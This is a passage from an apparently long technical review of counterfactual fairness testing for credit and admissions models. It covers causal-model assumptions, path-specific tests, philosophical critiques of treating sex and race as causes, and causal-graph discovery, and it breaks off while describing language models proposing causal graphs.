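The binary search assumes that a continuous feature always rises with its own background term. Otherwise, several values of the term could give the same salary. Equations with additive noise meet this condition automatically, and so can equations in which the noise is larger for some people than for others.

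The algorithm is a type of *particle filter*, a method that keeps a population of candidates and reweights them as each piece of evidence comes in. Standard results for particle filters guarantee that the error shrinks as the number of candidates grows. The algorithm's weakness is that redrawing candidates produces duplicates. Karvanen and colleagues tested it on random linear models, where they could compute the right answer. With 10 variables and nine recorded values, 10,000 candidates gave the right spread on average. With 50 variables and nine recorded values, only 4 per cent of the candidates were distinct, and the standard deviation averaged 0.38 of its true value with 1,000 candidates and still only 0.95 with a million. This matters for fairness tests because they match on every feature in the record, and a sample that is too narrow can leave out the counterfactuals that the model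 treats differently.

To test the algorithm on fairness, Karvanen and colleagues simulated a population of credit applicants with two genders and three ethnic groups. They trained three default-risk models on the simulated data and tested each on 1,000 applicants. For every applicant, they computed the predicted risk under all six combinations of gender and ethnicity and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest. The median gap was only 0.0003 for a model that used every feature, but the largest was 0.57. A model that did not use gender or ethnicity directly had about the same median gap, and its largest was 0.25. A test on a few dozen applicants could easily have missed the large gaps in either model.

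The third model used only non-sensitive features that directly affect default, such as income and education. Its gap was always zero because this version of the test holds those features at their recorded values. Education depends on gender and ethnicity in this artificial world, so the third model would probably fail the plain counterfactual test, which lets education change with them.

### Different models that fit the same data

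The computation so far assumes that the structural equations are known. In practice, a tester has to estimate them, and even perfect data may not determine what would have happened to one person.

Suppose, for example, that half of women and half of men own their homes, and let $U$ be a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1. In model 1, a person owns a home if $U = 1$. In model 2, taken from *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), a person owns a home if $U = A$.

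| Coin | Model 1: as a woman | Model 1: as a man | Model 2: as a woman | Model 2: as a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U = 0$ | rents | rents | rents | owns |
| $U = 1$ | owns | owns | owns | rents |

Both models predict the same data, with half of each sex owning their homes. Both also predict that an imaginary experiment assigning sex at random would find no effect. But a woman who owns her home would still own it as a man in model 1, while in model 2 she would rent. If the bank lends only to homeowners, its rule passes the fairness test for her under model 1 and fails it under model 2.

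Ibeling and Icard prove more broadly that, for causal models in general, any assumption strong enough to let a researcher derive counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is impossible to verify statistically. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures.

The earlier figure of 25 per cent for the woman who rents depended on such a conjecture. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, describe the whole family of models that fit data on one yes-or-no cause and one yes-or-no effect. In the home ownership example 60 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men rent. Let $\lambda$ be the share of people who would rent whichever sex they were. The data require only that $\lambda$ lie between 0.05 and 0.45. The chance that a woman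 who rents would own a home as a man is

$$\frac{0.6 - \lambda}{0.6}$$

which runs from 25 per cent to about 92 per cent. Using one $U$ with two cut-offs had quietly picked the lowest value, by assuming that nobody who would own a home as a woman would rent as a man. Gresele and colleagues show that data on other causes of the same effect can sometimes narrow the range.

Additive noise makes a similar choice for continuous features. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, points out that it always preserves rank, so that someone who earns more than most women would earn more than most men by the same margin. His alternative reverses the ranks and leaves the data and every experiment unchanged. Applied to the loan example, with $U_1$ distributed symmetrically around zero, it turns the salary equation into

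$$\text{salary} = 60 - 10A + (1 - 2A)U_1$$

Men's and women's salaries have the same distributions as before. But $U_1$ is now $-5$ for the woman who earns 55, so as a man she would earn $60 - 5 = 55$. Her savings would be 20 and her score 95. The bank rejects her both as a woman and as a man, so the test passes.

The result changes long before complete reversal, which hardly anyone would defend as an account of salaries. The bank approves her counterfactual only if her salary as a man is at least about 63.1. If her lead of 5 over the average woman became a lead of 3 over the average man, which is quite believable, the failure would disappear. De Lara recommends stating the assumption about individuals separately from the parts of the model that experiments can check, so that an analyst can change one without changing the other. For any failure that matters, a tester can vary the assumption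 this way and see how much the failure depends on it. Karvanen and colleagues are stricter and hold that a model should be fair under any reasonable causal model, so a failure under one of them is enough to show it is not fair in general.

Collecting more data doesn't help with this kind of error. Sinnott and colleagues tested this in simulations with known equations, where they could compare estimated counterfactuals with true ones. When they treated an ordered feature as unordered, the counterfactual error levelled off as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000, although the fit to the experimental distributions kept improving. On real census records, the model that ignored order fitted new data slightly better than the model that used it, but the two gave substantially different counterfactuals.

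They suggest choosing the noise by the type of feature. Unordered categories get the Gumbel-max race. Ordered ones get a single hidden score with cut-offs, so raising the score can never lower the category. This advice is sensible, but it is still an assumption and can be wrong. For ordered features whose levels people reach in stages, the hidden score had about twice the error of the method that ignored order (0.139 against 0.067). Schooling is arguably such a feature, since people finish one level before they start the next.

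### Getting a valid record out

Even with the right assumptions, the equations can produce invalid values. In the loan example, a man who earns 8 has $U_1 = -52$, so as a woman he would earn $-2$. Replacing this with zero would make the record valid, but the negative salary is a sign that the equation is wrong for low earners. A better fix is to have sex change salary by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. If women earn five-sixths of what they would earn as men, the man's salary becomes about 6.7, and the woman who earned 55 would earn 66 as a man instead of 65. Karvanen and colleagues build limits on valid values into the equations of their credit example, where age and education cap the length of employment and no loan is smaller than 5,000 euros.

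Categories are harder to handle than ranges. Datasets often store them as numbers, such as 1 for clerical work and 2 for sales. Sinnott and colleagues found that treating these codes as quantities, computing a counterfactual by subtraction and rounding it to the nearest code gave 2.8 to 8.2 times the counterfactual error of their own method in small simulated models. For unordered categories, the answer also depended on the arbitrary choice of codes.

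Many models instead take a category as *one-hot* columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. A program that generates each column separately can produce a person with two occupations or none. Fitting a separate regression to each column and picking the largest result avoids this, but in the same experiments it had 2.4 to 14 times the error. It is safer to compute the occupation as a single feature and convert it to columns at the end.

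*Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that some methods return a probability for each possible label of a categorical variable, which the tester must convert into a single label before the model can use it. Always choosing the most probable label would leave out the less likely versions of the person. In the home ownership example, it would turn every woman who rents into a man who rents, and a model that favoured homeowners would pass all of those tests. Sampling the label from these probabilities keeps the 25 per cent who would own a home.

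The program should round whole-number features only after it has computed the full record. If the model under test takes savings in whole thousands, for example, the program should still use the exact salary in the savings equation. Rounding earlier can pass small errors from parent features to their children, and these errors can change a decision near the cut-off.

A simple check catches many of these mistakes. The tester sets the sensitive attribute to the value it already has and runs all three steps. The result must match the original record, so the woman with a salary of 55 and savings of 18 must still have exactly those figures. Sinnott and colleagues prove that their method always passes, while a popular approximation that replaces the Gumbel-max race with a smoother version returned the wrong category with a probability of 0.06 to 0.16. The check finds only errors in the calculation.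 Sinnott and colleagues' method passed even when they deliberately gave it the wrong type of noise, and both home ownership models also pass.

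## Which effects of the attribute should be carried over

In the loan example, the woman the bank rejected would have had a higher salary and more savings as a man, and the bank would have approved her. The bank could accept every equation in that calculation and still object to the test because it bases its loans on salaries but did not set them. A causal graph shows which features would change with the applicant's sex, but not which of those changes the second application should include. That depends on what the bank may fairly rely on.

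### Resolving variables

The standard illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes how the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. In the usual causal graph, sex affects the choice of department, which affects admission. A full counterfactual test of an admissions model might therefore turn a woman who applied to history into a man who applied to mathematics. If mathematics admitted more of its applicants, the model could fail the test, although few people would call that discrimination by the admissions office.

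*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a *resolving variable*, meaning one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A tester applying this definition would keep resolving variables at their recorded values and recompute the attribute's other descendants.

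The label is a judgement. Kusner and colleagues accept department choice because applicants control it, and they hold that free will overrides any cultural conditions behind that choice. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from mathematics could reasonably disagree, and admissions records would not settle the disagreement. Even when everyone agrees on the labels, the tester needs the causal graph as well as the data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of features, outcomes and predictions can in general determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

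Unlabelled features need a default, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe two. A sceptical tester treats every path from the attribute as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. A "benevolent" tester accepts every path unless it runs through a *proxy*, a descendant of the attribute, such as a name or a language spoken at home, that should not affect the prediction. The sceptical tester would therefore recompute an unlabelled feature, while the benevolent one would copy it. When a record has dozens of features, the choice of default may change the second record more than any single label does.

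### Path-specific tests

Holding a whole feature fixed can be too crude. In the loan example, sex affects savings both directly and through salary, and a tester might object to only one of these effects. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore compare the actual decision with the decision in a world where the sensitive attribute differs only along the unfair paths. With one mediator $M$, their notation for the second decision is

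$$\hat{Y}_{a'}(M(a))$$

Here the attribute takes its new value $a'$ on the direct path and keeps its actual value $a$ on the path through $M$. This version suits a tester who objects to the attribute's direct effect but accepts its effect through $M$.

For any number of paths, *PC-Fairness* (2019) defines the effect for a person with record $o$ as

$$P(\hat{y}_{a' \mid \pi,\; a \mid \bar{\pi}} \mid o) - P(\hat{y}_{a} \mid o)$$

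where $\pi$ is the set of unfair paths and $\bar{\pi}$ contains all the others. A fair model has a difference of zero. If $\pi$ contains every path, the criterion becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

The algorithm in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) computes such counterfactuals by going through the graph twice with the same background factors. The first pass uses the attribute's actual value, so in a test, where the background factors come from abduction, it reproduces the person's record. The second pass uses the attribute's new value, and each equation takes a parent's second-pass value if the arrow from that parent lies on an unfair path, and its first-pass value otherwise.

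Suppose the tester accepts salary as a legitimate basis for lending. The applicant's salary stays at 55, and with her background factor of $-1.5$ her savings as a man become

$$5 + 0.3 \times 55 - 1.5 = 20$$

Her score is $55 + 2 \times 20 = 95$. The bank requires 108, so the rejection stands and the model passes. Other judgements give other records:

| Effects of sex carried over | Salary | Savings | Score | Decision |
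|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 18 | 91 | reject |
| Direct effect on savings only | 55 | 20 | 95 | reject |
| Effect on salary, and through it on savings | 65 | 21 | 107 | reject |
| All | 65 | 23 | 111 | approve |

The applicant, the equations and the model are the same in every row. The third row follows the method of Chiappa and Gillam, who correct a feature for the unfair effect of the attribute and pass the correction on to later features, but keep any direct effect on those features that they accept as fair. Its score is one point short of approval. The bank can therefore pass the test by successfully arguing either that salary is a fair basis for lending or that the direct effect of sex on savings reflects free choice. This is a good reason to settle the list of unfair paths before anyone runs the test.

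Path-specific tests can also produce odd records. A tester might let the bank use salary itself but object to any effect of sex that reaches the decision through savings. The model would then receive a salary of 55, but savings would be calculated from a salary of 65, giving savings of 23 and a score of 101. The second record would therefore describe a man whose savings match a salary other than his own.

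There is no technical procedure for choosing the paths. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021) write in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* that the choice requires domain knowledge and possibly discussions between policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists. In their example, the effect of gender on income is unfair in general but fair where it runs through education. Kilbertus and colleagues find judging every path tedious and expect that labelling variables instead will cover most cases.

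### Holding the causes of the outcome fixed

The definition used by Karvanen and colleagues seems to avoid the ethical question by holding fixed every non-sensitive feature that directly affects the real outcome, which for a bank is whether the borrower defaults. In their recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may change their given name, but their education stays the same because it directly affects job performance.

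For the loan applicant, the result depends on whether salary and savings affect default. If only salary does, salary stays at 55 and savings rise to 20, as they do when the tester accepts salary as a resolving variable. If both affect default, both keep their recorded values, and the bank's model passes because it does not use sex. The test can still detect a model that relies on given names, or on anything else that carries information about sex without affecting repayment.

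Evidence can help to show whether salary affects repayment, which is an advantage. But a feature can affect repayment and still be the result of discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a person who cannot get a job because an employer is prejudiced, and who then defaults on a loan because of unemployment. The definition of Karvanen and colleagues holds employment fixed and lets the lender count it against the applicant, which the original definition of counterfactual fairness does not allow. So Karvanen and colleagues have also made an ethical choice by letting a lender rely on any direct cause of default that is not itself a sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues admit that their position can seem unfair to banks, which would have to lend at rates that do not match borrowers' chances of success. They hope that fairer lending will eventually improve those chances.

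### Whether anyone can change sex or race

All these tests assume that a tester can change a person's sex or race in a model and work out what follows. But the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign people a race in an experiment. Pearl answers that an intervention can be meaningful even if nobody can carry it out. Kusner and colleagues agree, and call it counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not.

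Some of the smaller changes, such as changing the name on a résumé, are easy to make. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known study in which researchers randomly assigned names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies such as names because they find interventions on race or gender hard to conceptualize.

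Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, building on Kohler-Hausmann's 2018 criticism of causal models of discrimination, raise a different, conceptual objection that they think better experiments would not resolve. A structural causal model is *modular*, so each equation describes a separate mechanism and can be replaced without changing the others. Putting sex in such a model requires treating it as a trait that exists on its own and then causes differences in jobs and pay. They argue that many of these differences are *constitutive*, meaning they are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

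They compare this with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of Catholicism, so it makes little sense to call it an effect of being Catholic. Yet in a modular model, one could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday temple service for every Catholic and assume that Catholicism otherwise stayed the same. They see the Berkeley graph the same way. "Math is a male-y thing", they write, and if that changed, being a man or a woman would mean something different too.

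They use earlobes to show why this matters for fairness. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection isn't wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes make no difference to people's lives elsewhere. Sex discrimination is distinctively wrong because of the patterns in work, pay and expectations that a causal graph separates from sex and draws as its effects. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) makes a related point, describing race as a classification embedded in state institutions and reinforced in civil society.

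Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for dividing the effects of sex into direct and indirect ones. This criticism applies most strongly to path-specific tests. A tester who changes the applicant's sex but holds salary at 55 assumes that a salary of 55 means the same thing on a man's application as on a woman's.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow a tester to change it. If races do not exist, as racial sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race consists of social relations of power, they doubt that a tester can vary it separately from those relations. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated. They also argue that "the same person with a different race" is vague, since it fits many imaginary worlds and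 people will disagree about which is closest to ours. The choice of a causal model reflects somebody's standpoint. They want designers to state which theory of race they adopted, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

They write that counterfactual fairness implicitly assumes that a person's other features stay the same, but this is true only of attribute-only tests. Elsewhere they raise a better question, which is how anyone knows which features do not depend on the attribute.

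### How far a better causal model answers the critics

Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that race and sex are social constructs, and see this as a reason to use structural causal models. If sex and salary are linked, a test should change them together, as a counterfactual from a properly specified model does. They say critics of counterfactual reasoning overlook this. They describe such a model as a view of the problem that experts and stakeholders have agreed on, though not necessarily the only or the correct one.

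This is a good answer to the objection that tests leave out the links between sex and everything else. For a full counterfactual test, the dispute over the word "cause" may barely affect the direction of the changes. The male version of the applicant should earn more whether lower pay is an effect of being a woman or part of what being a woman involves.

The reply doesn't answer the objection to modularity, because a better-specified modular model is still modular. The figure of 10 in the salary equation comes from treating sex as a separate input. Abduction also assumes that the applicant's background factors would be the same if she were a man, which is hard to make sense of if sex shapes most of a person's life. The reply also doesn't help a tester who accepts salary and holds it at 55, because salary, a linked feature, then stays the same.

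Mossé and colleagues try to keep the causal claim while granting that race is made up of other features. They treat race as an *abstraction* of these lower-level features, as red is an abstraction of crimson and scarlet. If a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, it does so both because the thing is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, but that is no reason to deny that redness caused the peck. Similarly, nobody can change race without changing some of the features that make it up. The modeller has to specify which features make up race, in what Mossé and colleagues call an *alignment*.

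A tester could adopt this by marking some features as constituents of the attribute, which change along with it by definition, and others as its effects, which change through the equations. The approach does not determine which constituents to change. Turning a red object blue could mean making it cyan or turquoise, and changing an applicant's race could mean any of several sets of changes. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between them requires normative judgement, though the alignment makes the choice explicit so that others can challenge it.

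The critics dispute the claim that the edited record describes the same woman as she would be if she were a man. Their objections don't affect the experiment on the model itself.

### Average effects and stereotypes

A tester who isn't troubled by these arguments may still worry about applying a group average to an individual. The salary equation adds 10 to every woman's salary when the test changes her to a man, but this average can hide large differences between individuals, as averages can in comparisons of whole populations.

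Suppose sex lowers pay by 20 for half of women and does not affect the pay of the other half. The average effect is still 10. If the rejected applicant is in the unaffected half, she would still earn 55 and save 20 as a man, and the bank would still reject her. If she is in the affected half, she would earn 75 as a man, save 26 and score 127. Using the average effect gives a score of 111 in both cases, so the test reports a failure that may not exist. If the bank required a score of 120, the test would report no failure, even though there may well be one.

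The resulting records can also look like prejudice. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, race affects where people live because housing is segregated, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A counterfactual test might change a resident's race, move the resident to a heavily policed area and add an arrest. The equations describe housing and policing, but the new record would look the same if its author simply associated that race with crime. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly warn that treating race as a physical attribute might "widen and exaggerate" associations that injustice created.

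Abduction partly avoids stereotyping because it keeps what is particular to a person, such as this applicant's lead of 5 over the average woman, instead of replacing them with a typical member of the group. The tester also requires the same decision for both records in a pair, so relying on the association between the attribute and its effects does not help a model pass. The danger is greater if a developer later separates the pairs and adds the invented records to the training data as if they described real people, because a model could then learn the association from them.

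A more detailed causal model can reduce the problem. Mhasawade and Chunara criticize models that treat race as a purely individual attribute, because much of its effect comes through neighbourhoods and institutions. They cite evidence that patients from poor neighbourhoods can be more likely to return to hospital after sepsis than other patients with the same individual risk factors. If the model includes neighbourhood resources as a separate variable, the tester need not give an applicant from a well-off area the group's average disadvantage. Similarly, a salary equation that includes occupation could assign no pay gap to a nurse on a fixed national pay scale.

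Without such data, the tester can vary the size of the effect. The bank approves this applicant as a man only if her salary rises by at least about 8.1. An average pay gap of 10 is above that, but if the gap differs widely between occupations, the tester needs to know the gap in her occupation before calling the rejection discriminatory.

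## Where the causal graph comes from and what an error costs

The rejected loan applicant's counterfactual came from a finished causal graph. A tester with a real dataset first has to obtain a graph, and there are too many possible graphs to try them all. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> of them. In practice, testers ask people who know the field, run an algorithm on the data, or ask a language model to propose a graph.

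### Asking experts

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, asked two experts to independently list the direct causes of a credit decision and label each arrow as an acceptable or unacceptable influence. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.81 on whether an arrow exists and 0.74 on whether it is acceptable. Supervisory guidance and earlier research settled the remaining disagreements. These are good scores, but the graph had only five variables, and the experts judged only the arrows into the decision.

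Experts have more to disagree about in a larger graph. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university predicting which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time to study. One expert might think jobs explain all the racial differences in study hours, while another might add a direct arrow from race to study hours. Experts can also disagree about an arrow's direction or strength, and the available data may not show who is right.

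Voting on each arrow does not reliably resolve this. Suppose three experts draw these graphs:

- $A \to B \to C$
- $B \to C \to A$
- $C \to A \to B$

If two of three experts vote for each of the arrows $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $C \to A$, the majority graph is a loop, which no causal graph may contain. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, cite a theorem that applies more generally. With three or more variables, no voting rule can accept every possible set of graphs, always avoid loops, decide each arrow only on its own votes and without bias, and avoid simply copying one expert. Their method drops the third condition. It considers the arrows nearest the prediction first and skips any that would close a loop. A tester doesn't need a single combined graph and can run the test on each expert's graph.

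### What a discovery algorithm can settle

A *causal discovery* algorithm infers a graph from recorded data. Many such algorithms look for *conditional independence*, where two variables are unrelated among people who share the same value of a third. Let $A$ be sex, $B$ salary and $C$ savings. Suppose all three are related, but among people with equal salaries, sex and savings are not. Three graphs produce this pattern:

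- Sex affects salary, and salary affects savings ($A \to B \to C$).
- Savings affect salary, and salary affects sex ($C \to B \to A$).
- Salary affects both sex and savings ($B \to A$ and $B \to C$).

An algorithm that relies on conditional independence cannot distinguish between $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$, however many records it has, because all three graphs imply the same independences. Such graphs form an *equivalence class*, which the algorithm returns as $A - B - C$, with lines in place of arrows. It can rule out $A \to B \leftarrow C$, in which sex ($A$) and savings ($C$) would be unrelated overall but related among people with equal salaries ($B$).

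The graphs in this class lead to very different fairness tests. In the first graph, changing sex changes both salary and savings. In the other two, sex has no descendants, so the test changes only sex, and a model that ignores sex is certain to pass. Common sense is enough to choose the first graph here, because in the other two salary causes sex.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) consider the class of causal graphs that fit the background knowledge. They call a feature a definite descendant of the sensitive attribute if it is a descendant in every graph, a definite non-descendant if it is a descendant in no graph, and a possible descendant if it is a descendant in only some. They prove an exact criterion for telling these apart without listing all the graphs. They also prove that if nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute,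 every feature is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. The descendants are then the features that can be reached from the attribute by following directed edges, so the tester knows which fields to recompute even if the directions of some edges between them are unknown.

The direction of those undirected arrows matters for some tests and not for others. In the loan example, the full counterfactual raises the woman's salary by 10 and her savings by 5, whether salary affects savings or savings affect salary. The equations are linear and nothing else influences sex, so these changes equal the gaps between the averages for men and women. The direction does matter if the tester accepts salary as a fair basis for lending and holds it at 55. If salary affects savings, her score is 95, as before. If savings affect salary, her savings still rise by the full 5, to 23, and her score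 is 101.

Zuo and colleagues applied their method to 395 students taking mathematics, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The learned graph had four descendants of sex: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Changing sex moved the predicted grade by an average of 0.761 in a model that used every feature and 0.250 in one that left out only sex. Leaving out the four descendants as well reduced this to zero and increased the prediction error only from 3.49 to 3.51. But the researchers used the same graph to select the features and generate the counterfactuals, so the result was guaranteed to be zero, even if the algorithm had missed a fifth descendant.

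The proofs also assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias. A bank's records can easily violate the second assumption because they cover only people who applied. If sex and salary both affect who applies, they can be correlated among applicants even if sex has no effect on salary.

### How LiNGAM orients arrows

Some algorithms can orient more arrows because they assume more about the equations. LiNGAM (linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model) assumes that each feature is a weighted sum of its causes plus a background term, and that the graph has no loops. It also assumes that the background terms are independent of one another and not normally distributed (non-Gaussian). *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) points out that these assumptions imply that there are no hidden common causes.

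A small example shows how this reveals direction. Suppose salary is one unit above or below average with equal probability, and savings equal salary plus an independent shock of 1 or −1. (LiNGAM requires continuous background terms, but coin flips keep the arithmetic simple.)

- *Predicting savings from salary.* The error is the shock, which is 1 or −1 equally often whatever the salary.
- *Predicting salary from savings.* The best linear prediction is half of savings. When savings are 2 or −2, the prediction is exactly right. When savings are 0, it is off by 1 or −1.

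The size of the backward error depends on savings, which shows that the backward direction is wrong. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the backward error and savings both contain the same two background terms. A correlation test would miss this dependence because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions, so LiNGAM has to test for any kind of dependence.

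If the background terms are normal, the backward error is also independent of savings, so testing for independence can't reveal the causal direction. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that terms close to normal carry little information about direction in a limited sample, even when every assumption holds.

Du and Chen used LiNGAM to infer the causal graphs for CausalFT. In their graph for Adult, a widely used set of American census records, age influences marital status, and marital status influences gender. The second link is wrong, because getting married does not change a person's gender. A tester who followed this graph would change some people's gender when changing their age, and would leave marital status unchanged when changing their gender.

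Du and Chen checked the stability of their graphs by resampling the data 1,000 times. LiNGAM's graphs differed from one another by 1.6 arrows on average, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 for two other algorithms, PC and GES. They conclude that LiNGAM's graphs are "robust and reliable", but resampling measures only how much the graph depends on which records were sampled. If the data violate LiNGAM's assumptions, the same wrong arrow can appear in nearly every resample. The assumptions look doubtful here, because a gender coded as 0 or 1 cannot be a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous noise. Du and Chen nevertheless state that coding categories as numbers preserves the assumptions. This mistake does less harm in their work than it would in a counterfactual test, because they use the graph only to choose one feature to vary along with the sensitive attribute.

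### Testing over many plausible graphs

Valério and colleagues avoid choosing a single graph. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Resample the training data many times and run a discovery algorithm called BOSS on each resample. The tester can forbid certain arrows beforehand.
2. List every graph in each equivalence class that BOSS returns, and put them all in one collection.
3. Fit linear structural equations to each graph, using the resample it came from.
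4. For each person in the test data, compute one counterfactual per graph and run the classifier on it.
5. For each graph, calculate how often decisions switch.

The *positive switch rate* (PSR) is the share of people with a negative prediction whose counterfactual gets a positive one:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{number with } \hat{y} = 0 \text{ and } \hat{y}^{\text{cf}} = 1}{\text{number with } \hat{y} = 0}$$

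The *negative switch rate* is defined the same way for switches in the opposite direction. The spread of these rates across the graphs shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of graph.

They first tried this on 1,000 artificial records with a sensitive attribute $A$ and two other features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The classifiers used only $X_1$ and $X_2$. For logistic regression, changing $A$ from 0 to 1 gave these results:

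| Assumption given to the algorithm | Graphs | Mean positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| $A$ comes before $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 109 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_2$ | 100 | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ | 209 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

The first interval may be so wide because the graphs fall into two groups with very different switch rates. If 91 of the 100 resamples returned $A - X_1 - X_2$, with three graphs each, and the other nine returned a fully connected class, with six graphs each, the total would be 327. One of the three graphs and two of the six start from $A$, which gives 109. So about a third of the 327 graphs probably have a switch rate near 0.58 and most of the others a rate of zero, which means the mean of 0.205 isn't typical of either group.

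The last row is more worrying because its answer is wrong and its interval is narrow. Valério and colleagues drew $A$ at random, so nothing caused it. When they forbade the arrow from $A$ to $X_1$, the two were still related in the data, so the algorithm had to draw an arrow from $X_1$ to $A$ instead. Changing $A$ then had almost no effect. The interval is narrow because nearly all the graphs contain this mistake. The other two classifiers gave similar results. For a random forest, the values in the first, second and last rows would be 0.221, 0.577 and 0.008.

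The same procedure gave firmer results on COMPAS, a set of court records from Broward County, Florida. Valério and colleagues trained classifiers to predict who would reoffend within two years, without using race as an input. The team assumed that race, age and sex come before the features describing criminal history and the current charge, and do not affect one another. With logistic regression, changing race from white to African-American switched the prediction for 26.5 per cent of white defendants who had been predicted not to reoffend (interval 24.5 to 29.1). The reverse change switched the prediction for 39.1 per cent of African-American defendants who had been predicted to reoffend (37.4 to 41.7). The corresponding rates were 42.2 and 37.2 per cent for a random forest, and 28.8 and 28.2 per cent for gradient boosting.

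For gradient boosting, both ends of the interval round to 28.8 per cent. The interval reflects only differences among the 352 graphs. They all use linear equations, even for counts such as juvenile felonies, and assume no hidden common causes.

On Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the test without any assumptions indicated no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues required age, native country, race and sex to come before all other variables, the test showed with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. These results are less reliable than the COMPAS ones because the resampling used only 10 replicates and the equations treated each category of a feature such as occupation as a separate column, which can produce invalid records.

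Valério and colleagues also measure disagreement about the arrows with an entropy score, which is 0 if all the graphs have the same arrows and 1 if every arrow appears in half of them. On Adult, the ordering raised this score from 0.50 to 0.67. They explain that without the ordering, the algorithm consistently produced unrealistic arrows. But they also suggest that a rise in entropy means the data do not support the new assumption. Adult is a good counterexample, since hardly anyone would drop the assumption that occupation does not cause sex just because the entropy rose.

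### What a missing arrow costs

If a tester in the loan example leaves out the direct arrow from sex to savings but keeps the other effects, the woman's savings as a man come to 21 instead of 23, and her score comes to 107. The bank requires 108, so the test passes when it should fail.

Kareem and Çeliktaş measured the effect of such errors on 10,000 artificial credit applicants, whose demographics they matched to figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. Their metric, the *Causal Harm Rate*, is a path-specific switch rate. It is the share of applicants whose decision changes when gender changes but acts only along the paths that the lender has declared unacceptable, with acceptable mediators held at their recorded values. In one version of the data, gender directly lowered the chance of approval:

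| Graph used for the test | Causal Harm Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.430 | 0.419 to 0.441 |
| Arrow from gender to the decision omitted | 0.012 | 0.008 to 0.018 |
| One false arrow added | 0.445 | 0.434 to 0.456 |

The second figure is the same as for applicant data to which Kareem and Çeliktaş added no gender bias, and it is well below 0.05, their limit for compliance. A lender that published the wrong graph would have passed while approving 45.0 per cent of men and 16.3 per cent of women.

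If the model receives gender as an input, an attribute-only test would catch this omission, but not a missing arrow from sex to savings.

The false arrow did little harm, probably because a tester who fits the equations to data will usually estimate a false arrow's effect as close to zero. Leaving an arrow out fixes its effect at zero regardless of the data. One experiment with one extra arrow is weak evidence, but it supports including a doubtful arrow when its direction is clear. An arrow drawn backwards can do harm, as the artificial data of Valério and colleagues show.

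### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can draw on what people have written about jobs, schools and pay, knowledge that a dataset doesn't contain. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) tested how well five models recover a causal graph from the names of its variables. Each model was told which variable was the sensitive attribute but was given no data. It had to separate background variables, which the attribute does not affect, from later variables, and put the later variables in causal order. A program then drew arrows from the attribute and the background variables to every later variable, and from each later variable to all those after it in the order.

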